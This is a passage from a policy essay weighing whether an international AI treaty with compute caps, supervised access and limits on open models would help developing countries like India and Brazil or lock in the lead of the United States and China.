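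Baker and colleagues point out that shocks such as the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to unusually quick international cooperation. An AI disaster might do the same. Negotiators would then probably use whatever text was ready, so it would help to work out the details of both inspections and access beforehand.

### Whether a bargain would fix the present hierarchy in place

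Today's leaders could keep their lead even under all five terms. A limit on new training runs does not remove the models American and Chinese companies have already trained, or the chips that run them. Supervised access would let developing countries use AI without necessarily letting them build their own. CNAS recommends helping other countries use AI applications partly because this would reduce how much frontier compute they want for themselves. A government that suspects the same motive behind a treaty would have some evidence in this recommendation.

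Having no agreement may also preserve the hierarchy. O'Keefe expects the countries that develop advanced AI first to take a disproportionate share of the gains, which would make it harder for others to catch up. Stauffacher cites a UN finding that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, had no part in any of the major international AI initiatives. Without a treaty, these countries would still face chip rules written by the suppliers.

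A compute limit could help countries that are behind catch up. Suppose the leading developer trains with 10^26 FLOP, another country's developer trains with 10^24, and both double their compute every six months. After five years they would use about 10^29 and 10^27 FLOP, so the leader would still use a hundred times as much. With a fixed cap of 10^26, the second developer would reach the leader's level in about three years and four months.

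This assumes that the second country can get the chips, so a cap without guaranteed access would be a poor bargain for India or Brazil. It also covers only training, and the leader would still have more chips for running models, more experience and probably better algorithms. If the treaty body lowered the cap to offset improvements in algorithms, countries without those improvements would fall further behind.

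Open models make the choice harder. They are probably the cheapest way for poor countries to gain access, and Stauffacher notes that Chinese developers release several of their leading models for anyone to use and adapt. But nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so there would be good reason for a strict treaty to ban the release of the most capable ones. Developing states could then lose a benefit they already have in return for benefits that suppliers have only promised.

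The treaty could protect India from having to accept a permanent division between leaders and followers by expiring after ten years unless members renewed it. But the MIRI team wants a halt to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and a fixed end date would encourage companies to prepare for when the limits expire.

Another protection would be a voting rule that required any change to the threshold to win both a majority of states with many chips and a majority of states with few. This would prevent the United States and China from lowering the threshold by themselves, as they could under the MIRI draft. But it would also slow every revision, and better algorithms can make a compute threshold outdated within a year or two.
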